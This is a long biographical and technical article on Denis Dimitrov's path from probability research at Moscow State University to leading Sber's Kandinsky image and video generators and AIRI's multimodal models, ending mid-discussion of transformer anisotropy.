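# Denis Dimitrov: from Moscow State University to Sber AI and AIRI

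## Mathematical training and teaching at Moscow State University

Denis Valerievich Dimitrov is a Russian mathematician and machine-learning researcher who has helped lead the development of Kandinsky, a family of models that generate images and video. Kandinsky belongs to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, which brands itself and its technology businesses as Sber. Dimitrov's early industrial work appeared under the name of Sber AI, the bank's research unit, where he led the team that trained the first Kandinsky models, according to a speaker biography from the internet company Yandex. He is also affiliated with AIRI, the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute in Moscow, whose *Annual report* counts 2024 as the institute's fourth year. The Kandinsky team still works at the bank. In September 2026 its researchers presented an add-on for controlling the dynamics of events in generated video,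 CNews reported in *Исследователи Сбербанка научили нейросети «понимать» течение времени при генерации видео* (2026).

Dimitrov graduated from the Faculty of Mechanics and Mathematics of Moscow State University, according to *Denis Dimitrov*, his speaker biography for Startup Village 2025, a Russian technology conference. Neither the biography nor *Dimitrov, Denis Valer'evich*, his entry in Math-Net.Ru's Russian index of mathematicians, gives his graduation year. *Статистические методы определения неоднородностей волкнистых материалов* (2022), his abstract for the university's Lomonosov-2022 conference on finding irregular regions in fibrous materials, lists him as a postgraduate student in the faculty's Department of Probability Theory and Alexander Bulinski as his supervisor. The sources do not establish whether he has since received the degree of candidate of sciences, the Russian counterpart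 of a PhD.

He has also taught at the university, but the only source for this is one sentence in his Startup Village biography, written in the present tense as of 2025. The sentence gives no course, department or starting date, so it is unclear whether he teaches a regular lecture course or an occasional seminar.

Bulinski, a professor in the same department, is a probabilist. His list of works (*Список научных трудов*) begins in 1974 and includes a central limit theorem for random fields (random quantities attached to points in space) from 1976. By the late 2010s he was also working on how to estimate measures of information from a sample. *Statistical Estimation of Conditional Shannon Entropy* (Bulinski and Kozhevin, 2019) treats the case of a discrete outcome that depends on several continuous factors. Dimitrov's two papers with Bulinski belong to the same research programme, so Bulinski,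 as his supervisor, probably had considerable influence on the choice of subject.

### Entropy from the distance to a neighbour

The first paper concerns Shannon entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a random quantity is. If the quantity takes the value $x$ with probability $p_x$, its entropy is

$$H = -\sum_x p_x \log p_x .$$

A fair coin has entropy $\log 2$, or about 0.69 nats, the nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms. A coin that always lands heads has entropy zero. For a random vector in $d$ dimensions with probability density $f$, an integral replaces the sum:

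$$H(f) = -\int f(x)\log f(x)\,dx .$$

Differential entropy is the average of $-\log f$ over points drawn from the distribution with density $f$. For a uniform distribution on an interval of length $L$, it equals $\log L$, so unlike discrete entropy, it becomes negative when the distribution is narrow enough.

In practice, the statistician doesn't know the density $f$ and has only $N$ observed points. The naive approach is to divide the space into cells, count the points in each and compute the entropy of the resulting histogram. Cardiff University's *Statistical entropy estimation* explains that fixed cells work poorly on uneven data because they are almost empty where points are sparse and blur the detail where points are dense. Smoother density estimates also work poorly when the dimension is high and the sample is small.

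L. F. Kozachenko and N. N. Leonenko found a way to estimate entropy without estimating the whole density. They measured the distance from each point to its nearest neighbour, which is short in crowded regions and long in sparse ones, and calculated the entropy from these distances.

Take a sample point at $x$ and draw a small ball of radius $r$ around it. The ball has volume $V_d r^d$, where $V_d$ is the volume of the unit ball (2 on a line, $\pi$ in the plane). Any other sample point lands inside with probability of about $f(x)V_d r^d$. All $N-1$ of the others miss the ball with probability

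$$\left(1 - f(x)V_d r^d\right)^{N-1} \approx e^{-(N-1)f(x)V_d r^d}.$$

Let $r_i$ be the distance from the $i$-th point to its nearest neighbour. The formula implies that $(N-1)V_d r_i^d$, the volume of the empty ball scaled up by the sample size, behaves like an exponential random variable with mean $1/f(x)$, the reciprocal of the density.

Entropy, however, calls for the average of $-\log f$, and the average of a logarithm is not the logarithm of an average. For an exponential variable with mean $1/f(x)$, the logarithm has mean $-\log f(x) - \gamma$, where $\gamma \approx 0.577$ is Euler's constant. The shortfall is the same at every point and in every dimension, so adding $\gamma$ once repairs it. The result is the Kozachenko–Leonenko estimator:

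$$H_N = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\left((N-1)V_d r_i^d\right) + \gamma .$$

For example, four points on a line at 0, 1, 3 and 6 have nearest-neighbour distances of 1, 1, 2 and 3. With $N-1=3$ and $V_1=2$, the four logarithms are $\log 6$, $\log 6$, $\log 12$ and $\log 18$, or 1.79, 1.79, 2.48 and 2.89. Their average is 2.24, and adding 0.577 gives about 2.82 nats.

Four points are far too few. A uniform distribution with entropy 2.82 would cover an interval almost 17 units long, while these points span 6. Even in ideal conditions, each logarithm varies around its mean with a standard deviation of about 1.28. This variation does not shrink as the sample grows, because each logarithm still depends on a single neighbour, so only averaging over many points reduces the error. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Fixed-k Nearest Neighbor Density Functional Estimators* contrasts this method with the more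 obvious one of first estimating the density consistently, which requires using more neighbours as the sample grows. Fixing the number of neighbours and correcting the bias takes less computation and can converge faster.

### What the entropy paper proves

The estimator was already well known when Dimitrov began working on it. *A Class of Rényi Information Estimators for Multidimensional Densities* (Leonenko, Pronzato and Savani, 2008) had presented consistency results for a broader class of entropies, using the distance to the $k$-th neighbour. But some proofs in the literature were faulty, as Bulinski and Dimitrov noted in the background to their 2018 paper, *Statistical estimation of the Shannon entropy*. They aimed to prove, under wide conditions, that the one-neighbour estimator works.

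"Works" has two meanings here. An estimator is asymptotically unbiased if its expected value approaches the true entropy as $N$ grows, and $L^2$-consistent if its expected squared error approaches zero. $L^2$-consistency is the stronger property, since an estimator can be right on average and still vary widely.

The difficulty lies in a step that the calculation above skips. As $N$ grows, the distribution of the scaled volume approaches an exponential one, but this alone does not make the average of its logarithm approach the right value. A few freakish distances could spoil the average, either because two points nearly coincide or because one point sits far from all the rest. Bulinski and Dimitrov therefore require three integrals to be finite:

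- The first limits the logarithm of the distance between two independent draws. It must have slightly more than a finite mean, in a sense that the integral makes exact.
- The second uses the largest average density over small balls centred at $x$. Some positive power of this quantity must have a finite expectation, which restrains sharp peaks.
- The third uses the smallest such average. Some negative power of it must have a finite expectation, which restrains regions where the sample is extremely thin.

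Under these conditions the estimator is asymptotically unbiased. For $L^2$-consistency, the first condition has to hold for the square of the logarithm, and the other two are unchanged.

Both results hold if the density is zero outside a bounded region and lies between two positive constants wherever it is not zero. This simpler test covers many cases, but the general conditions are much broader. For example, the density $1/(2\sqrt{x})$ on the interval from 0 to 1 tends to infinity at zero but still satisfies all three conditions, because the second only has to hold for some positive power, however small.

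The normal distribution fails the simple test for the opposite reason, since its density approaches zero in the tails without reaching it. Bulinski and Dimitrov handle it separately, using the fact that the average density over a small ball around any point is at least a fixed fraction of the density at the centre, which keeps the third integral finite. Their theorems therefore cover every Gaussian vector that has a density. The true entropy of such a vector is $\frac{1}{2}\log\det(2\pi e\Sigma)$, where $\Sigma$ is its covariance matrix. For the standard normal distribution on a line, this is about 1.42 nats.

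Other authors had obtained rates of convergence by assuming a smooth density. Bulinski and Dimitrov's two theorems are more general because they do not assume smoothness, but they give no rate. They prove that the error goes to zero without showing how large it is for a sample of, say, a thousand points. The paper appeared in *Acta Mathematica Sinica* in 2019 and has 27 citations on Math-Net.Ru.

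### Comparing two distributions

The second paper moves from one distribution to two. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far a distribution $P$, with density $p$, departs from another distribution $Q$, with density $q$:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \int p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,dx .$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise. Two normal distributions with the same variance and means one standard deviation apart have a divergence of 0.5 nats. $D(P\,\|\,Q)$ and $D(Q\,\|\,P)$ generally differ, and $D(P\,\|\,Q)$ is infinite if $P$ puts probability where $Q$ has none.

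The neighbour method carries over. Suppose there are $n$ points from $P$ and $m$ points from $Q$. For each point from $P$, measure the distance $r_i$ to its nearest neighbour in its own sample and the distance $s_i$ to the nearest point in the other. The first reveals $p$ at that spot and the second reveals $q$. When the two logarithms are subtracted, Euler's constant and the ball volume cancel, leaving

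$$\hat D = \frac{d}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{s_i}{r_i} + \log\frac{m}{n-1}.$$

If the first sample is again 0, 1, 3 and 6 and the second is 2, 4, 5 and 8, the points interleave, the cross-distances are 2, 1, 1 and 1, and the estimate is about 0.01. Moving the second sample eight units to the right changes the cross-distances to 10, 9, 7 and 4 and raises the estimate to about 1.80.

Wang, Kulkarni and Verdú (2009) had already presented an estimator of this kind in *Divergence estimation for multidimensional densities via κ-nearest-neighbor distances*. They proved that it was asymptotically unbiased and $L^2$-consistent, and found that it generally converged faster than earlier algorithms in experiments on high-dimensional data. In *Statistical estimation of the Kullback-Leibler divergence*, Bulinski and Dimitrov (2019) again contribute broader conditions, under which they prove both properties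 for estimates built from $k$-nearest-neighbour distances in two independent samples. The conditions resemble those of the entropy paper, but they must control both densities around points drawn from $P$. The results hold for any two Gaussian distributions with densities.

The journal *Mathematics* received a version of *Statistical Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence* on 25 January 2021 and accepted it on 28 February, according to the paper's index record (Bulinski and Dimitrov, 2021). The abstract adds mixture models and explicitly describes this addition as part of what is new. The addition is useful in practice because data pooled from several sources rarely follow a single bell curve, and a mixture of several often fits them better.

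### Fibres and change points

Dimitrov's 2022 conference abstract applied the divergence estimates to detecting a hidden region in a block of fibrous material that differs from the rest, for instance because its fibres run in another direction. Earlier researchers had moved a small window through such a material and estimated the entropy of the fibre directions inside it. Dimitrov compared the inside of each window with the outside.

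In his model, every fibre has a centre, placed uniformly at random in the block, and a label such as its direction. Labels follow one distribution inside the hidden region and a different one outside it. For each window in a chosen family, the procedure computes a statistic from the estimated divergence between the labels inside and outside the window. It takes the window with the highest value as its estimate of the hidden region. Dimitrov reports a proof that, under broad conditions, this estimate comes close to the true region when there are enough fibres. The abstract does not include the proof, and Math-Net.Ru does not list a full paper that contains it.

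On 10 October 2022 Dimitrov spoke on a related problem, estimating entropy and divergence from nearest neighbours, at the seminar "Infinite dimensional analysis and mathematical physics". The seminar's next session, a week later, was held at Moscow State University (Sizykh, *Задача Дородницына*, 2022). His talk applied the estimates to finding change points in multidimensional data. A change point is the moment when the process behind a series of observations starts to follow a different law, as when a machine develops a fault. A large divergence between the observations before and after a candidate moment suggests such a change. Estimating divergence from neighbour distances does not require assuming the form of either law in advance. Облакова and Касупович (2024), in *Имплементация процедуры Кульбака-Лейблера к задаче о разладке во временных рядах различной природы*, likewise used an estimated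 Kullback–Leibler divergence for series with unknown statistical characteristics.

By then Dimitrov had been leading projects at Sber for about two years, so he continued his mathematical work alongside the industrial job for a while, though it is unclear for how long. Math-Net.Ru lists eight publications for him. The two with Bulinski are in mathematical statistics, and the other six, from 2022 to 2024, concern machine learning. The one later talk in the index, given at Innopolis University in May 2024, was also on machine learning and covered diffusion methods for generating images and video from text.

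## Industrial research at Sber AI, from handwriting to image generation

It is unclear when Dimitrov joined Sber or in what post. According to his Startup Village biography, he led a project there, Digital Peter, in 2020, but the biography is the only source for his being at the bank that year. The first firm date is March 2021, when *Digital Peter* (Potanin, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) listed his affiliations as Sber and Moscow State University.

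His later titles are easier to date. On 17 June 2023 he appeared at the St Petersburg economic forum as Sberbank's executive director for data research, according to photo captions from RIA Media Bank (2023). Russian House, a Russian cultural centre in Belgium, used the same title in an undated article and placed him in the bank's AI Future Technologies Department. The article describes Kandinsky 2.2, released in July 2023, and has autumn-themed pictures, so it probably dates from that autumn. The earliest use of "managing director" is in his slides for a talk on 11 October 2024, *Diffusion (and more) text-to-video generation methods* (Dimitrov, 2024). He was therefore probably promoted between autumn 2023 and October 2024.

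The title is a rank that at least one colleague also held. Semen Budenniy already appears in the forum captions from June 2023 as a managing director and the head of a department.

### Digital Peter

Much of what Peter the Great wrote by hand is still unavailable to scholars, and his handwriting is hard to read. Digital Peter was an attempt to transcribe it automatically. Historians in St Petersburg selected manuscripts from 1709 to 1713. Annotators outlined each line on the scanned pages by hand and matched it to the same line in a transcript. This produced 9,694 pairs of image and text, containing about 51,000 words. Potanin and colleagues set aside 1,527 of them for testing.

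One network found the lines on a page, which turned out to be fairly easy, and a second had to read them. The baseline version of the second network assigned a probability to each of 61 characters at each of 255 successive positions along a line.

Nobody had marked where one letter stopped and the next began, so the network learned with connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which adds up the probabilities of all the alignments that yield the correct text. The network's alphabet includes a blank, shown here as a hyphen. To read a line, the program takes the most likely character at each position, merges consecutive repeats and deletes the blanks, so "PP-E-TT-E-R" becomes "PETER".

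The main measure was the character error rate, which is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct the output, divided by the length of the true text. The baseline scored 10.5%, or nearly three mistakes in an average line of about 27 characters. The baseline read 21.7% of lines perfectly and got 44.4% of words wrong.

Sber then ran an open competition on the data, and nearly 1,000 teams took part. Potanin and colleagues drew on the best entries to improve the baseline. They stopped squeezing every line into the same width, added slightly rotated and stretched copies of the images, enlarged the recurrent layers and changed the optimiser. The error rate fell to 5.7%, compared with 7.7% for the best of eight existing recognition models on the same manuscripts.

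The remaining gain came from a language model, a statistical model of which characters tend to follow which. For each candidate reading $c$ of an image $x$, the program computes

$$Q(c) = \log P(c\mid x) + \alpha \log P_{\text{lm}}(c) + \beta\,|c| ,$$

and picks the reading with the highest total. The first term measures the fit to the image and the second the fit to the language. The third rewards length, because the language model on its own favours short strings. A dictionary would have worked badly here: a vocabulary drawn from 93% of the training text missed more than a fifth of the words in the rest. The team used sequences of six characters instead, and added seventeenth-century Russian texts. This brought the error rate down to 3.5%, or about one mistake per line. The final system read 52.3% of lines perfectly, though it still got 19.4% of words wrong.

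So the final system could produce a useful draft, but a historian would still have to check every line. Much of the improvement came from the contestants' methods, which matters in deciding who deserves credit.

### Making more handwriting

A few thousand lines are very little training data. A follow-up paper, *Handwritten text generation and strikethrough characters augmentation* (Shonenkov, Karachev and colleagues, 2021), described two ways to generate more. Dimitrov was again a co-author, and *Computer Optics* published the paper in 2022.

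The first method, HandWritten Blots, trains the network to read crossed-out characters, because the transcripts include characters that Peter crossed out in the manuscripts. It draws random looping curves over clean text, varying their slant, size and transparency.

The second, StackMix, makes images of new text by joining pieces of existing images. It locates each letter using a network already trained to read the lines. If a given letter is the network's most likely prediction at $k$ of its $N$ positions, the letter takes up about $k/N$ of the image's width. In an image 1,000 pixels wide with 200 positions, a letter predicted at four of them is about 20 pixels wide. StackMix then splits text from elsewhere into chunks with a maximum length of three to eight characters, finds an image of each chunk in the training data and pastes the images side by side. For Digital Peter, the new text came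 from Russian writing of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries.

Shonenkov and colleagues tried aligning the pieces better to hide the visible seams between them, but this did not improve recognition. They report that both methods significantly reduced errors in tests on ten datasets, including the papers of the philosopher Jeremy Bentham.

Sber AI also developed GHOST, a face-swapping model whose images were the end product, unlike StackMix's, which served only to train a handwriting-recognition model. Dimitrov's undated biography for YaTalks, a Yandex conference, describes GHOST as a "one-shot" deepfake generator, meaning it needs only one picture of the face to be inserted. Math-Net.Ru also lists a two-page paper from 2022 on synthesising realistic multimedia content, though its title does not mention GHOST. Dimitrov wrote it with Andrey Kuznetsov, his closest research collaborator,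 and three others, including Anastasia Maltseva.

### Malevich and Kandinsky 1.0

In January 2021 OpenAI presented DALL-E, which generated images from written descriptions, but did not release the model. Sber built its own version for Russian, ruDALL-E, in two sizes. On 2 November 2021 it published the smaller one, Malevich (also called ruDALL-E XL), which had 1.3 billion parameters.

Malevich is autoregressive: it writes a picture roughly as a language model writes a sentence. An autoencoder, a network that compresses images and restores them, first turns each training picture into a grid of 32 by 32 codes. The main model then learns to predict these 1,024 codes in order, each from the description $y$ and the codes before it:

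$$p(z_1,\dots,z_{1024}\mid y)=\prod_{i=1}^{1024}p(z_i\mid z_1,\dots,z_{i-1},y).$$

Sergey Markov, then head of experimental machine learning at SberDevices, another Sber business, described the rest of the process in Serokell's *How Sber Built ruDALL-E*. The autoencoder turns the finished grid into a 256-by-256-pixel picture. The system makes several of these, and a second model, ruCLIP, picks the one that best fits the description. A third model enlarges it to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels.

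The training data consisted of 120 million image-text pairs. According to Markov, both sizes of the model together took 24,256 GPU-days of computing, or about 66 years on a single GPU. Early versions drew a cat with three ears, and requests for a book cover produced shapes that only resembled letters. An inherent weakness of the method is that the model cannot revise a code once it has chosen it.

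Kandinsky 1.0 was the larger ruDALL-E model, with 12 billion parameters, renamed without a change in method. Markov had already described it as ruDALL-E XXL in late 2021, but Dimitrov's slides date Kandinsky 1.0 to 14 June 2022.

### The change to diffusion

The method changed to diffusion with Kandinsky 2.0 on 23 November 2022. A diffusion model starts with random noise across the whole image and removes it in steps, rather than building the picture piece by piece.

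Training runs the process in the other direction. Take an image $x_0$, mix in random noise $\varepsilon$, and call the result

$$x_t=\sqrt{a_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-a_t}\,\varepsilon .$$

As the step $t$ increases, $a_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, and the image disappears. The network takes $x_t$, the step and the description as input and predicts the noise. Its loss is the squared difference between this prediction and the true $\varepsilon$. Once trained, it can start from pure noise and remove a little at a time until a picture remains.

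Every step revises the whole image, so later steps can correct early mistakes. The process is slow because one picture can take dozens of passes through the network. Kandinsky 2.0 reduced the computation by working on compressed images, an approach called latent diffusion. It had 2 billion parameters and accepted descriptions in 101 languages. According to SourceForge's *rudall e*, a copy of the project's description, Sber AI's researchers developed it with scientists from AIRI, using data from Sber AI and SberDevices.

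### The image prior

Kandinsky 2.1 followed on 4 April 2023. Its main addition was the image prior, which *Kandinsky* (Razzhigaev, Shakhmatov and colleagues, 2023) describes in detail.

The prior relies on CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns texts and images into vectors, or embeddings, so that a caption's vector is close to that of the picture it describes. The team found that the generator produced better pictures from CLIP's image vectors than from text encoders alone. Since a user supplies only text, the prior predicts the image vector from the text vector. The generator then uses the predicted vector and a second, multilingual encoding of the text.

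In the full model, the prior is itself a diffusion model with a billion parameters. The team also tried much simpler priors, including a single linear layer, which only multiplies the text vector by a matrix and adds a constant.

Razzhigaev and colleagues compared the results by Fréchet inception distance (FID). Like the divergence in Dimitrov's papers with Bulinski, FID measures how far apart two distributions are. A recognition network turns real and generated images into lists of features, and each set gets a mean $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The distance is

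$$\text{FID}=\|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2+\operatorname{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right),$$

where $r$ stands for real and $g$ for generated. Lower is better. The paper has these scores for a standard set of 30,000 captions:

| Model | Availability | FID |
|---|---|---|
| eDiff-I | Proprietary | 6.95 |
| Imagen | Proprietary | 7.27 |
| Kandinsky 2.1, linear prior | Open | 8.03 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Open | 8.59 |
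| GigaGAN | Proprietary | 9.09 |
| Kandinsky 2.1, diffusion prior | Open | 9.86 |
| DALL-E 2 | Proprietary | 10.39 |
| GLIDE | Open | 12.24 |
| IF | Open | 15.10 |
| Kandinsky 1.0 | Open | 15.40 |
| DALL-E | Proprietary | 17.89 |
| Malevich | Open | 20.00 |
| GLIGEN | Open | 21.04 |

The team presented 8.03 as the best score of any open model at the time, but that score belongs to the linear prior. The 3.3-billion-parameter model that the paper describes uses the diffusion prior, which scored 9.86, worse than Stable Diffusion 2.1. The 15.10 for IF is also the team's own measurement, but IF's developers had reported 7.19, which would have put IF first among the open models.

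The diffusion prior was still worth keeping because its pictures matched their descriptions best, both in human judgements and by CLIP's measure. Using a prior clearly mattered too, since the score without one was 25.92. The success of the linear version was a surprise. Even a linear prior trained on 500 pictures of cats could handle "astronaut riding a horse". The team took this as a sign that the relation between CLIP's text and image vectors may be close to linear.

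### Kandinsky 3.0 and the move to video

Kandinsky 2.2, released in July 2023, kept the prior and used a larger CLIP image encoder, according to ai-forever's project page, *Kandinsky 2*. Four months later, Kandinsky 3.0 dropped the prior. Arkhipkin, Filatov and colleagues (2023) wanted a simpler design with better text understanding, so they let the generator work directly from the output of a large language model's encoder, as described in *Kandinsky 3.0 Technical Report*.

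This seems to reverse what the team had found for 2.1, but the text encoder was now far bigger, with 8.6 billion parameters against 0.62 billion in Kandinsky 2.2. It made up most of the new model's 11.9 billion parameters. The network that removes the noise grew much less, from 1.2 to 3 billion. The team also added 200,000 labelled images from Russian and Soviet culture, because the data collected from the web contained almost none.

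To make the model faster, they trained a version that needs four steps where the original might need 50. It ran almost 20 times faster but followed descriptions less well. The report calls this version Kandinsky 3.1, but Dimitrov's slides call it Kandinsky Flash and use "3.1" for an April 2024 combination of it with Kandinsky 3.0.

The first video model, Kandinsky Video 1.0, came out on 22 November 2023, the same day as Kandinsky 3.0. It used one model to generate key frames and another to fill in the frames between them. In his slides, Dimitrov presented this division as a way to manage with limited computing power, and wrote that a single model gives the best quality if there are enough processors.

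Kandinsky 4 was planned as a single model, and the main obstacle was the number of tokens in a video. Ten seconds of video at 1,280 by 720 pixels has 240 frames, which come to 864,000 tokens if each frame is compressed separately. The new model was a diffusion transformer, which in its basic form compares every token with every other, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of tokens. Dimitrov's team built an autoencoder that also compressed the clip eightfold in time, which left 108,000 tokens and cut the comparisons by a factor of 64. They aimed to reduce the number of tokens to 27,000.

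According to the slides, the team's goal was to generate videos up to a minute long in full high definition, the level of OpenAI's Sora. In October 2024 the team was still training a 2.7-billion-parameter model on clips of 256 by 256 pixels. Kandinsky 4.0 came out that December and 4.1 in June 2025. Nikita Kiselev, a data scientist at Sber AI, says in his CV that for 4.1 he trained a new model to animate still images and adapted the text-to-video model to more than 70 characters from Russian culture.

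### How much of this was Dimitrov's work?

According to his YaTalks biography, Dimitrov led the team that trained every image generator from Malevich to Kandinsky 2.2, as well as GHOST, Digital Peter and the multimodal model RUDOLPH. His Startup Village biography describes him only as one of the generators' creators. Speakers often write or approve such biographies themselves, so neither is strong evidence.

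The order of authors on a machine learning paper is a partial check on who did what. The first author has usually done the most hands-on work and the last has often supervised it, although nobody enforces this convention.

The author lists do not clearly support the claim that Dimitrov led Digital Peter. On the main paper, Mark Potanin is first, Dimitrov second and Andrey Chertok last. On the handwriting generation paper, Alex Shonenkov is first, Dimitrov fifth and Chertok again last. Chertok was a managing director at Sber AI, according to his lecture slides, *Ключевые тренды в области ИИ*, though the projects he lists there do not include Digital Peter. Dimitrov may have run the project day to day under Chertok, which would fit both the biographies and the author lists.

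The claim about ruDALL-E is harder to support. Markov told Serokell that researchers from five organisations had contributed to ruDALL-E, and that much the same team had built ruGPT-3, Sber's Russian language model. Sber's own account, reproduced in the research database ИСТИНА, lists the same five: Sber AI, SberDevices, Samara University, AIRI and SberCloud. The model's page, Sber AI's *ruDALL-E Malevich (XL)*, credits Sber AI and SberDevices jointly. The commit history in ai-forever's *rudalle-Malevich* (2021) shows that Shonenkov uploaded versions of the model himself. In *Emojich*, Shonenkov, Bakshandaeva and colleagues adapted Malevich to draw emoji, with Shonenkov as first author and Dimitrov as third. Dimitrov could have led Sber AI's part of the work, but "the team that trained" ruDALL-E also included people from outside Sber AI.

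The evidence is much better from Kandinsky 2.1 onwards. Dimitrov is the last of ten authors on the 2023 paper, the last of nine on the Kandinsky 3.0 report, and the last of twelve on the later conference version, *Kandinsky 3*, by Arkhipkin, Vasilev and colleagues. Kuznetsov comes just before him each time, and the two are joint corresponding authors of the 3.0 report. Kuznetsov's YaTalks conference biography, *Andrey Kuznetsov*, lists the release of Kandinsky and Kandinsky 2.0 among his achievements. He and Dimitrov seem to have led the work together. Vladimir Arkhipkin, fourth on the 2023 paper, is first on both Kandinsky 3 papers and probably did much of the building. Maltseva is third on the 2023 paper and fourth on the 3.0 report.

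Markov's role is consistent with this. The introduction to *Эпоха разумных систем*, his December 2025 interview in the Belarusian journal *Наука и инновации*, describes him as Sberbank's director for the development of AI technologies, in charge of research on models including Kandinsky and GigaChat, the bank's language model. That job is wider than running the Kandinsky team, so he probably oversees the programme the team belongs to, although no source describes the reporting lines. In 2023 he was more of an outside partner. Razzhigaev and colleagues thanked "Sergey Markov and his team" for their feedback and for helping to collect, label and process the data, but did not list him as an author.

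## FusionBrain at AIRI and his research collaborators

While Dimitrov's team was building the Kandinsky models at Sber, he worked on FusionBrain, an AIRI project on multimodal models, which handle more than one kind of data. The idea was to train a single model on many tasks at once, in the hope that what it learned from one would help with the others.

*FusionBrain* (Dimitrov, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2022) described a broad programme covering text, images, audio, video, program code, time series and graphs such as molecular structures. The models were meant to answer questions about videos, take IQ tests and handle "hidden" tasks, for which they had seen no examples in training. They were also meant to need less data, computing and human labour. The models the team later published dealt mostly with text and images.

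### One model for four tasks

A competition in 2021, the FusionBrain Challenge, had already tried the idea on a smaller scale. Bakshandaeva, Dimitrov and colleagues (2023), in *Many heads but one brain*, describe its four tasks:

- Translate code from Java into Python. The score, CodeBLEU, measures how closely the result matches a correct translation.
- Read handwritten words in Russian or English. The score is the share of words without a single mistake.
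- Find objects in a picture from written descriptions. Some descriptions are traps, such as "a pink chair" when the chair is grey. The score, F1, penalises both missed objects and false finds.
- Answer questions about a picture. The score is the share of correct answers.

Each score runs from 0 to 1, so a perfect total is 4. For the handwriting task, the organisers collected 82,661 images of Russian words, which they called the largest Russian handwriting dataset in the world.

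The four tasks had to share at least a quarter of all parameters (the threshold in the paper's formula is 0.3), and the shared parameters had to be useful, so entrants could not simply bundle four separate models.

The organisers built a baseline around GPT-2 Medium, an OpenAI language model trained on text. They froze some of its weights, so training could not change them, and added layers that convert each kind of data into vectors GPT-2 can process. For example, a handwritten word becomes an image 512 pixels wide, which the program cuts into 64 vertical strips. Each strip becomes one vector, and GPT-2 processes the vectors as if they were words in a sentence. The organisers also added separate output layers for each task. They trained the handwriting layers with CTC, the method used in Digital Peter.

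The team then compared this shared model with four copies of the same design, each trained on one task. They also tested leading specialised models:

| Task | Four separate models | One shared model | Specialised models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code translation | 0.123 | 0.132 | 0.309 |
| Handwriting | 0.533 | 0.587 | 0.761 |
| Object detection | 0.193 | 0.191 | 0.359 |
| Questions about pictures | 0.307 | 0.327 | 0.955 |
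| Total | 1.156 | 1.237 | |

Sharing one model across the tasks raised the total score by 7%, with two-thirds of the gain coming from handwriting. Detection scored 0.002 lower, but that difference means little, especially since the team stopped training the separate detector while it was still improving. Oddly, code translation helped with handwriting, although these two tasks have the least in common. A shared model trained without code translation scored only 0.566 on handwriting.

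The specialised models still scored far higher than the baseline. But the 0.955 scored by the specialised model for questions about pictures overstates its advantage, because it chose from a fixed list of answers, while the baseline had to write its own.

The savings are clearer than the gains in quality. The shared model had 988 million trainable parameters, compared with 3.28 billion for the four separate ones, and it trained in 35 hours instead of 48.5. Bakshandaeva and colleagues also report 28% less carbon dioxide, but this is exactly the reduction in training time, so it is not a separate saving.

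Forty-one teams entered. The winner, qbic, scored 1.680 with a model that shared 55.9% of its parameters. This total isn't directly comparable with the table, which covers only the English part of the tests. The leaderboard in *Many Heads but One Brain* (2021), an earlier account of the competition, lists an entry labelled "unitask" in third place with 0.910, but the third prize went to a shared model with 0.907. "Unitask" probably means separate models, and if so, sharing gave no clear advantage at that level.

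### RUDOLPH

RUDOLPH was a 2022 model for text and images. Unlike Malevich, which could only generate pictures from descriptions, it could also generate text from pictures.

It does this by treating text and images as one sequence. According to Sber AI's *RUDOLPH-2.7B (XL)*, the page for the largest version, the sequence has room for 384 text tokens, then 576 image tokens, and then another 128 text tokens. Like Malevich, the model is autoregressive. It draws a picture by predicting the image from the text on the left, and it writes a caption or answers a question by predicting the text on the right from the image. An attention mask, which controls which earlier tokens the model can use at each position, lets one network work in both directions.

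Sber AI published at least three sizes of RUDOLPH. The smallest, *RUDOLPH-350M (Small)*, had 350 million parameters, the middle one 1.3 billion and the largest 2.7 billion. The middle one was trained on 141 million text-image pairs, according to its page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The largest was trained on fewer pairs, 119 million. In October 2022 Sber's developers uploaded another version, *RUDOLPH-2.7B-FBC2*, whose name suggests it was for FusionBrain Challenge 2.0. That competition covered only text and images and included hidden tasks.

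Dimitrov's biographies for Startup Village and YaTalks credit him with leading this work. The model pages credit the Sber AI team, which is consistent with the biographies but doesn't confirm that he led it.

### OmniFusion

OmniFusion pursued a similar goal with fewer resources by connecting an existing image encoder, which turns a picture into vectors, to an existing language model with 7 billion parameters. The language model was either a proprietary one or the open model Mistral. A small network between them, called an adapter, converts the image vectors into a form the language model can use.

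Goncharova, Razzhigaev and colleagues trained OmniFusion in two stages (*OmniFusion Technical Report*, 2024). First they trained only the adapter and the markers for the start and end of an image, using 1.2 million captioned pictures. Then they fine-tuned the model on conversations and questions about images. All the training ran on eight Nvidia A100 processors.

A simple adapter with two layers worked best. Replacing it with a transformer layer lowered scores by up to four points on tasks that involve reading text in images. The team suspected that CLIP's image vectors are already so well aligned with language that a simple conversion is enough. Results with the linear prior for Kandinsky 2.1 had suggested the same.

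The image encoder and the training data also mattered. Replacing a standard CLIP encoder with the much larger InternViT-6B raised the score for questions about text in images from 57.2 to 61.6. Adding 20,000 Russian document examples raised the score on DocVQA, a test of questions about documents, from 46.8 to 62.8, a surprisingly large gain for so few examples.

AIRI said in its 2023 annual report that OmniFusion matched or beat LLaVA, an open model with 13 billion parameters, on ten benchmarks. AIRI's chief executive called OmniFusion Russia's first multimodal model in the report, although RUDOLPH had come out the year before. Elsewhere in the report, AIRI makes the more defensible claim that it was the first Russian multimodal *dialogue* model.

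### Inside language models

The same group wrote two papers on what happens inside a transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models. A transformer represents each token as a vector and changes that vector layer by layer.

*The Shape of Learning* (2023), which appeared at a conference in 2024, is about how these vectors spread out. If most of them lie along a few directions, they are anisotropic. One common measure of anisotropy is the share of the total variation that lies along the strongest direction,

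$$\frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2},$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the matrix of centred vectors, from the largest down. A value near 1 means that the vectors lie almost on a line.

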